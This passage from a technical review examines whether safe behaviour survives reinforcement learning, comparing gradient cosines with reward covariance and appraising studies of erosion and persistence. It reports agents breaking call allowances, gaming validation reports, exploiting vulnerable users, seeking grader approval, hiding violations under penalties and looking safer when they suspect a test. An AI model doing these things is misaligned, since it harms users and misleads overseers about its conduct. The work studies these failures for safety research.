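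Full carry-over is a strong assumption. A commenter on *Physics of RL* also states this assumption explicitly, and adds that some motivations may spread because they let a model improve its reward faster. In the *Physics of RL* model, the skills attached to a way of reasoning improve in proportion to how often the policy uses that reasoning. Reasoning about the grader could therefore have no covariance with reward early in a run but a positive covariance later, once the policy has become good at it. The evidence on real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reward-seeking grew across checkpoints of o3, but vigji (2026) could not reproduce the effect on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*.

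### Selection compared with gradient cosines

When the reward and a penalty score the same responses, the gradient cosine is roughly the correlation between the two sets of advantages. In the first example, that correlation is −0.16 if rewards are 0 or 1. Selection and the cosine can still give different results because they measure different things.

| | Covariance with the advantage | Price estimate | Gradient cosine |
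|---|---|---|---|
| Requires | Labels on logged responses | Held-out responses, labels and two checkpoints | Extra backward passes on separate batches |
| Available | Before the update | After the update | Before the update |
| Includes | The reward and any penalty within it | Everything that changed the policy | The directions of the two gradients |
| Misses | Separate losses and carry-over between prompts | The cause of the change | The coefficient and behaviours the safety term does not score |

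The penalty coefficient is the most common reason the cosine and the covariance disagree. Raising it from 0 to 0.3 in the first example leaves the cosine at −0.16 but changes the covariance from +0.032 to −0.016. The gradients still conflict, but the safety term now outweighs the reward term.

The gradient of a KL penalty can have a strongly negative cosine with the reward gradient while the violation rate stays the same, because the two may conflict only over phrasing. The labels ignore phrasing, so the covariance stays near zero. Noise, by contrast, shrinks a measured cosine toward zero but only makes a covariance less precise.

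Comparing gradients is more useful than measuring covariance when violations are too rare to sample. A supervised loss on safe examples has a gradient even if no sampled response is unsafe, and a negative cosine between that gradient and the reward gradient can indicate a conflict that the labels miss. If the cosine is clearly negative but the covariance is zero, the developer should check how many unsafe responses the covariance estimate includes before treating the conflict as harmless.

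## Judge the reports of erosion and persistence

Gradients and covariances describe the pressure on a policy at only one stage of training, so a developer has to rely on experiments to learn whether safe behaviour survives a whole run. The published experiments seem to disagree. Some report that reinforcement learning destroyed safe behaviour within about a hundred updates, and others report that it left safety intact. Asking four questions about each report resolves much of the disagreement.

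1. Was a safety term active during the run? Without one, erosion shows what the reward does when nothing opposes it, and persistence may only show that the reward was harmless.
2. Did the reward pay for violations? If safe and unsafe attempts earn the same, the selection rule predicts no change in the violation rate, even with no safety term.
3. How long was the run? As the log-odds model showed, a policy headed for near-total violation can look safe early on, and in the supervised experiments with SafeGrad the weaker defences kept losing ground as training went on.
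4. Did the researchers test safety outside the training data? A penalty can remove the violations it scores and leave others in place.

### Erosion under a reward that pays for violations

Shen's reinforcement-learning experiments are the most direct test, because the reward function favored violations and only some of the agents were trained with a penalty. In one task, the agent completes a list of jobs by computing locally or calling an outside service, with a stated allowance of calls. Each job list has two versions that differ only in whether the allowance is small or large, so Shen could measure skill and obedience separately. The table gives results from 48 attempts per allowance.

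| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small allowance: task completed with no violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Small allowance: work done | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Large allowance: work done | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Large allowance: permitted use of the extra calls | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

Training on the task reward alone cut safe completion to about a third of its starting level. Adding the penalty raised it above the starting level, so here the safety term strengthened safe behavior as well as preserving it. The penalized agents also lost little skill. With the large allowance, they did almost as much work as the unpenalized agents and usually used the extra calls. With the small allowance, they did much less work than the unpenalized agents, but much of the difference came from calls the unpenalized agents had no permission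 to make.

The fall to 25.0% is far too large to be chance. The rise to 91.7% is less certain, since it amounts to nine more safe attempts out of 48, and those 48 attempts covered only 24 different job lists.

An agent can earn a higher reward without doing more work. In another of Shen's tasks, the agent repairs software and publishes a validation report, and the reward depends on the report. Before training, the agent broke a rule in 1 of 48 attempts. After training on the task reward, it broke one in all 48, and its score for actual repair was 0.07. An agent trained with the penalty broke no rule in 48 attempts and scored 0.81 for repair.

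Two of Shen's findings affect how to interpret a reassuring early result. One is that mixing in harmless tasks delayed the rise in profitable violations on the service task but did not prevent it. When every training task rewarded a violation, the violation rate was 81.3%, compared with 18.8% after the same amount of training in the run described earlier, where only a quarter of the tasks did. By the end of longer runs, the rate was above 95% with either mixture.

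The other concerns violations that seem to be new. On nine job lists, the untrained model committed no violation in 36 attempts. After task-only training, 32 of 36 attempts contained a profitable violation. Shen calls this emergence, but training may have amplified an existing habit, since a model with a violation rate of 8% would have about a 5% chance of showing none in 36 attempts. Either way, a developer who sees no violations in a few dozen attempts before training has little assurance that none will appear during it.

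#### A penalty that arrives late

Shen also continued training an agent that had already learned to violate the rules, once on the task reward alone and once with the penalty. The table shows how many of 48 attempts included at least one violation.

| Task | Continued without the penalty | Continued with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an outside service | 44 | 34 |
| Allocating resources | 43 | 31 |
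| The allocation task in a workshop setting | 46 | 35 |

The agent that had the penalty from the start broke the rules of the service task in 4 of 48 attempts. The test sets and amounts of training differ, so the gap between 4 and 34 is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that preventing a habit is much easier than removing one. This fits the log-odds model, in which an update changes a very common behaviour as slowly as a very rare one.

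#### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

Outside the training tasks, task-only training eroded safety in one workflow but not in another. In the release workflow described earlier, the untrained model completed 67.2% of attempts safely. Task-only training lowered that rate to 53.1%, while training with the penalty raised it to 89.1%. In a harder workflow that combined changing evidence with changing permissions, the rate was 42% before training, 45% after task-only training and 56% after training with the penalty. Almost half of the penalized agents' attempts there still failed the safety test.

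Agents trained only on the validation task and tested on new resource allocations show a similar limit. The rate of profitable violations was 32.3% before training, 45.2% after task-only training and 27.4% after training with the penalty. But when Shen counted all violations, the untrained model and the penalized agent each committed 39 in 62 attempts, so the penalty kept the overall violation rate at its starting level.

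These conditions favour a penalty, because the program detected every violation and λ was large enough for the tasks. The 128-update run had no penalty, so it does not show how long a penalty would remain effective.

### Safety training that ended before the run

Most developers start reinforcement learning from a model that has already had safety training, and some rely on that training to last. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested how well it lasts when the reward favors harmful behavior. They trained 11 chat models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with GRPO for 300 steps. Their published settings list no safety term.

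The models talked with simulated users in three settings. A therapy-style chatbot discussed problems such as substance abuse, a general chatbot advised people who were thinking of trying something harmful for the first time, and a third chatbot answered political questions. Half of the users gave higher scores for encouragement or agreement, and the other half for sound advice or balance. A language model played the users and supplied the reward. A different model scored the responses for harm, and the main measure was the difference in harm scores between the two groups.

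In the therapy setting, larger models ended with smaller gaps (rank correlation −0.84). In the other two, larger models ended with larger gaps (+0.81 for advice and +0.72 for politics). The paper's title says the direction of safety training's effect depends on the setting, but it was the effect of model size that reversed. Eshuijs and colleagues isolated safety training only in the therapy setting, where they trained two seven-billion-parameter models that had never had it. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, whereas chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. So earlier safety training helped in that setting, but whether it ever makes things worse is untested.

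To find out why model size had opposite effects in the two settings, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between size and harm. The correlations came close to those in the therapy setting only after they also stated the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to respond better to a clear signal that care is needed, and also to be better at inferring from a user's tone that encouragement will score well.

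The reward offers a simpler explanation for part of this. In the models' responses to exploitable users, the harm score alone accounted for 65% of the variation in reward on political questions, 29% in the advice setting and only 5% in the therapy setting. In therapy, a model could raise its reward by asking the user questions or dropping cautious phrases, so encouraging harm was less necessary. These figures are not conclusive because they depend on which responses the models happened to produce. If a model never encouraged a user, the data does not show how much reward encouragement would have earned.

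The length of a run matters because a gap can appear late in training. The four-billion-parameter Qwen model had no gap for about the first half of training, but then its gap rose sharply and ended above those of the two smaller Qwen models. It would have passed a trial of 150 steps. The seven- and 14-billion-parameter models also started with no gap, so their first responses did not distinguish them from the four-billion-parameter model, which later failed.

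Ordinary safety benchmarks were also poor predictors of the final gaps. The researchers tested seven, and only a test of sycophancy was a strong predictor in the advice setting (−0.87, where a higher benchmark score means a safer model). The same test was not a reliable predictor in the therapy setting. A developer who wants to know whether safety training will survive a particular reward has to test it against that reward.

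### When the pressure toward safety stops

Developers often train in stages, and the last stage may reward only the task. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studied this sequence in a toy model. Very small neural networks chose between completing a task and following a rule in 144 situations. In 60 of these, the simulated human environment never rewarded the task action, so choosing it counted as a violation. The networks trained for 20,000 rounds in that environment, about 139 per situation, and then for 3,000 rounds in a sandbox that rewarded the task action every time.

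Some networks learned by supervised training to predict which action the environment would reward, and used the prediction as their probability of acting. Among those that trained only on each new observation, the violation rate rose from under 0.7% to 99.9% within 500 sandbox rounds, or about 3.5 rounds per situation. A network that also replayed its whole history started with a violation rate below 0.1% and ended at 12.3%.

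That 12.3% is close to what simple counting would give. Suppose a learner begins with one imaginary record of each kind, then sees n rounds that reward the rule and m that reward the violation. Its estimate, and so its violation rate, is

(1 + m) / (2 + n + m)

For n = 139 and m = 21, this is about 14%. The network's apparent resistance to the sandbox came only from averaging over a history in which the sandbox was still a small part.

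The same formula shows that a low average rate can coexist with an early first violation. While m is much smaller than n, the violation rate in each sandbox round is about m/n. Adding these rates up gives roughly m²/2n expected violations, so the chance of having seen none is about exp(−m²/2n). It falls to one half when

m = √(2n · log 2)

For n = 100, that is 12 rounds, although it takes 100 rounds for violations to become as common as compliance. Ten times as much earlier training delays the reversal tenfold but the first violation only about threefold. The supervised network with full replay followed this pattern:

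| Rounds per situation before the sandbox | Sandbox rounds until violations reach 50% | Median sandbox rounds until the first violation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15 | 6 |
| 139 | 129 | 16 |
| 1,389 | 1,197 | 48 |

Networks trained by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, are closer to the reinforcement learning that developers use. Without replay, they ended at 100% violations. With full replay, they stayed at about 0%, but this apparent protection arose because replay changed the reward itself, which on average no longer favored violations. For each old record it drew, the program sampled a new action from the current policy and rewarded it if it matched the action that the environment had originally rewarded. After 21 sandbox rounds, about 87% of the records for a forbidden situation still rewarded compliance. By this reasoning, the policy should switch abruptly to violations once sandbox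 records outnumber the older ones, but the experiment stopped long before that point.

This is closer to keeping a share of the old safety tasks in the training mix than to replaying past successes through a supervised loss, which leaves the current reward unchanged. The share of old tasks has to stay large enough. Replaying only the latest 2,000 rounds gave the supervised network little protection, and its violation rate responded to the sandbox over about 8 rounds per situation, compared with 154 for full replay.

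Replay also preserved bad habits. When Brennan and colleagues ran 2,000 sandbox rounds first, the supervised network with full replay still violated the rules about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds in the human environment. Without replay, the network's violation rate fell below that level within about 30 rounds.

None of these networks had a KL penalty or a penalty on violations. Brennan and colleagues propose repeating the experiment on a language model, including runs with a KL penalty toward a policy that has learned the rules. They expect a stronger penalty to slow the erosion. Such an experiment would come very close to showing how long a regularizer remains effective.

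### Persistence when the reward checks only answers

The main report of persistence is *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), which examines models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with a program checking the answers. It concludes that this kind of training keeps safety guardrails in place, and supports this with a theorem and tests on harmful prompts.

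#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem groups a model's responses to a prompt into a finite number of patterns. It assumes that each pattern r has a fixed chance g(r) of being correct and a fixed chance s(r) of being safe. The policy that best balances the reward against a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability of each pattern by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), as in the earlier derivation. Its safety rate is then the reference model's average of s · w divided by its average of w. Subtracting the reference model's own safety rate gives

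change in safety rate = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where both the covariance and the average are over the reference model's responses. If safety and correctness are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and the safety rate does not change, whatever the value of β.

The algebra is right, but the independence assumption is doubtful when an agent can cheat. For the bug that the coding agent cannot repair honestly, every success is a violation, and at β = 0.1 the formula gives the same near-total violation as the earlier calculation.

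Cho and colleagues argue that a well-designed reward makes independence hold, for example by giving zero reward outside the target task. Every response to a harmful request then gets the same reward, so the ideal policy for that request is the reference model. But the run computes the KL penalty only on the training prompts, which are mathematics problems. The objective therefore doesn't constrain the policy on harmful requests that never appear in training, and its behaviour on them can change because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt.

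For cases without independence, the paper bounds the worst-case change in the safety rate by the square root of the χ² divergence between the new policy and the reference model. This bound is weak at the coefficients the researchers used, which were β = 0.0001 for the seven-billion-parameter models and β = 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one. If each pattern either always succeeds or always fails, the best policy at such a β almost never uses a failing pattern, and the bound comes to √(1/p − 1), where p is the reference model's success rate. The bound then allows the safety rate to change by up to 33 percentage points when p = 0.9, and by any amount when p is 0.5 or less.

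#### What the tests found

Cho and colleagues tested each model before and after training on 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets, and used a classifier to identify harmful responses. The rate of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points across six models trained by reinforcement learning. It rose by about 25 points for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

The results are split in a way the average doesn't show. The next table combines the paper's published rates for the five sets, weighting each set by its number of prompts.

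| Starting model | Training | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
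| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average harm rate fell only because of two runs that started from a mathematics model with hardly any guardrails to lose. In the other four runs, the harm rate rose. The increases for the seven-billion-parameter Instruct models are small enough to be noise. The largest model's rise from 9.8% to 13.8% is probably not noise, since it is more than three standard errors. Nearly all of that rise comes from the biggest prompt set, where the rate went from 9.9% to 15.7%.

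Reinforcement learning on checkable answers eroded refusals much less than supervised fine-tuning did, but it may still have eroded them somewhat in the model that refused most often before training. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is imprecise because the supervised models were trained on different data.

The reward did not favor harm in any of these runs, so under the selection rule we would expect small changes with or without a KL penalty. No run omitted the penalty for comparison, and at β = 0.0001 it can't have prevented much change. Cho and colleagues stopped their own runs early and tested only the finished models, so their results do not show whether the harm rate was still rising. Harmful requests also test only one kind of safety. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks can make a model less likely to decline questions it cannot answer, or less faithful to instructions,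 and neither change would appear in these figures.

### Rewarding good conduct during the run

A developer can also reward safe behaviour directly. In a June 2026 study, OpenAI trained a model mostly on standard reinforcement-learning data, with a small share of tasks that rewarded beneficial traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The model did better on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour than one trained with the same amount of computation but without those tasks. Most of the benchmarks looked quite different from the training tasks.

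This is good evidence that a small amount of safety training can generalize broadly while a model trains on other tasks. It is weaker evidence about what happens when rewards conflict, because the trait tasks and the ordinary tasks were separate prompts. The two rewards did not have to oppose each other on the same response, as a reward for passing tests and a penalty for editing them do. The number of improved benchmarks also does not show how large the improvements were. An open replication found weaker results on other models, which suggests that the benefit depends on the starting model or the details of training.

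### Long runs followed by checkpoint

Few reports follow a long run from one checkpoint to the next, and most of those measure something other than unsafe acts. The best-known one from a frontier model is the July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research of the reasoning model o3. The researchers compared checkpoints from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that had no safety training, to test whether later ones put more weight on pleasing the grader.

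They fine-tuned each checkpoint on invented documents about coding style. According to the documents, the graders in reinforcement learning reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while another authority prefers ordinary for-loops. That authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. The opposing preference matters because documents that only praised list comprehensions might make a model write more of them simply by mentioning them. With two conflicting preferences, the model had to follow one over the other. Later checkpoints followed the graders' preference more often.

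vigji's failed replication on Olmo 3 used checkpoints that the model's developers had published from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The two results can both be right, since the models and their training differ in many ways. A null result on Olmo 3 makes it less likely that every such run produces a reward-seeker, but it does not explain away what happened to o3.

Neither study tests a regularizer. The o3 run had no safety term and was not compared with a matching run that had one. The Olmo study compares two stages of training, not training with and without a safety term, so the absence of reward-seeking can't be credited to a regularizer. The measured choice was also between two harmless ways of writing a loop, which shows whom a model tries to please but not whether it would do something unsafe to please them. A direct test would start two runs from the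 same checkpoint, add a safety term to one, and measure the same unsafe behaviour in both at regular intervals.

Long runs can also distort safety measurements. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models that are identical except that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The longer-trained model was roughly twice as likely to mention in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The post cites work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that found such awareness makes models look safer than they are.

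Erosion could go unnoticed if a model comes to suspect more often that it is being tested. Suppose it behaves unsafely in 20% of attempts when it does not suspect a test and in 5% when it does. If the share of attempts in which it suspects one doubles from 20% to 40%, the measured rate of unsafe behavior falls from 17% to 14%, although the model behaves as before in each case. Developers who compare checkpoints should therefore record how often the model mentions being tested, and compare safety rates separately for attempts with and without such remarks.

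*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* does track unsafe behaviour by training step, plotting a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model's rate of reward hacking next to its rate of misaligned behaviour on other evaluations. In runs where the model reasoned about the hack, the paper also reports more of this wider misalignment without a penalty than with one. This comparison comes closer to testing a safety term than either study of reward-seeking does. But a penalty can teach a model to hide a violation instead of giving it up, so the lower rate with the penalty needs support from evidence that the penalty could not have influenced.

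### The four questions answered

| Study | Safety term active? | Did the reward pay for violations? | How long? | Safety tested outside the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | Penalty of 1 in some runs | Yes | Up to 128 updates with task reward only | Yes, in new workflows |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | None listed | Yes, with half of the users | 300 steps | No, only in the three training settings |
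| Brennan and colleagues (toy networks) | No, but some networks replayed old records | Yes, always in the sandbox | 3,000 sandbox rounds after 20,000 others | Only before the sandbox |
| Cho and colleagues | KL penalty with β of 0.0001 or 0.001 in their own runs | No | Stopped early; finished models only | Yes, on harmful prompts |
| OpenAI, beneficial traits | Reward for good conduct on a small share of tasks | Not by design | Same computation as the baseline | Yes, on more than 50 benchmarks |
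| OpenAI and Apollo Research, o3 | No | Not measured; the test concerned coding style | Several checkpoints of one run | Reward-seeking only |
| vigji, Olmo 3 | Not compared | Not measured; the test concerned coding style | Before and after reinforcement learning | Reward-seeking only |
| *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* | Not compared | Not measured | About three extra weeks | Awareness of tests only |
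| *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* | Penalty in some runs | Yes | Measured by training step | Yes, on separate evaluations |
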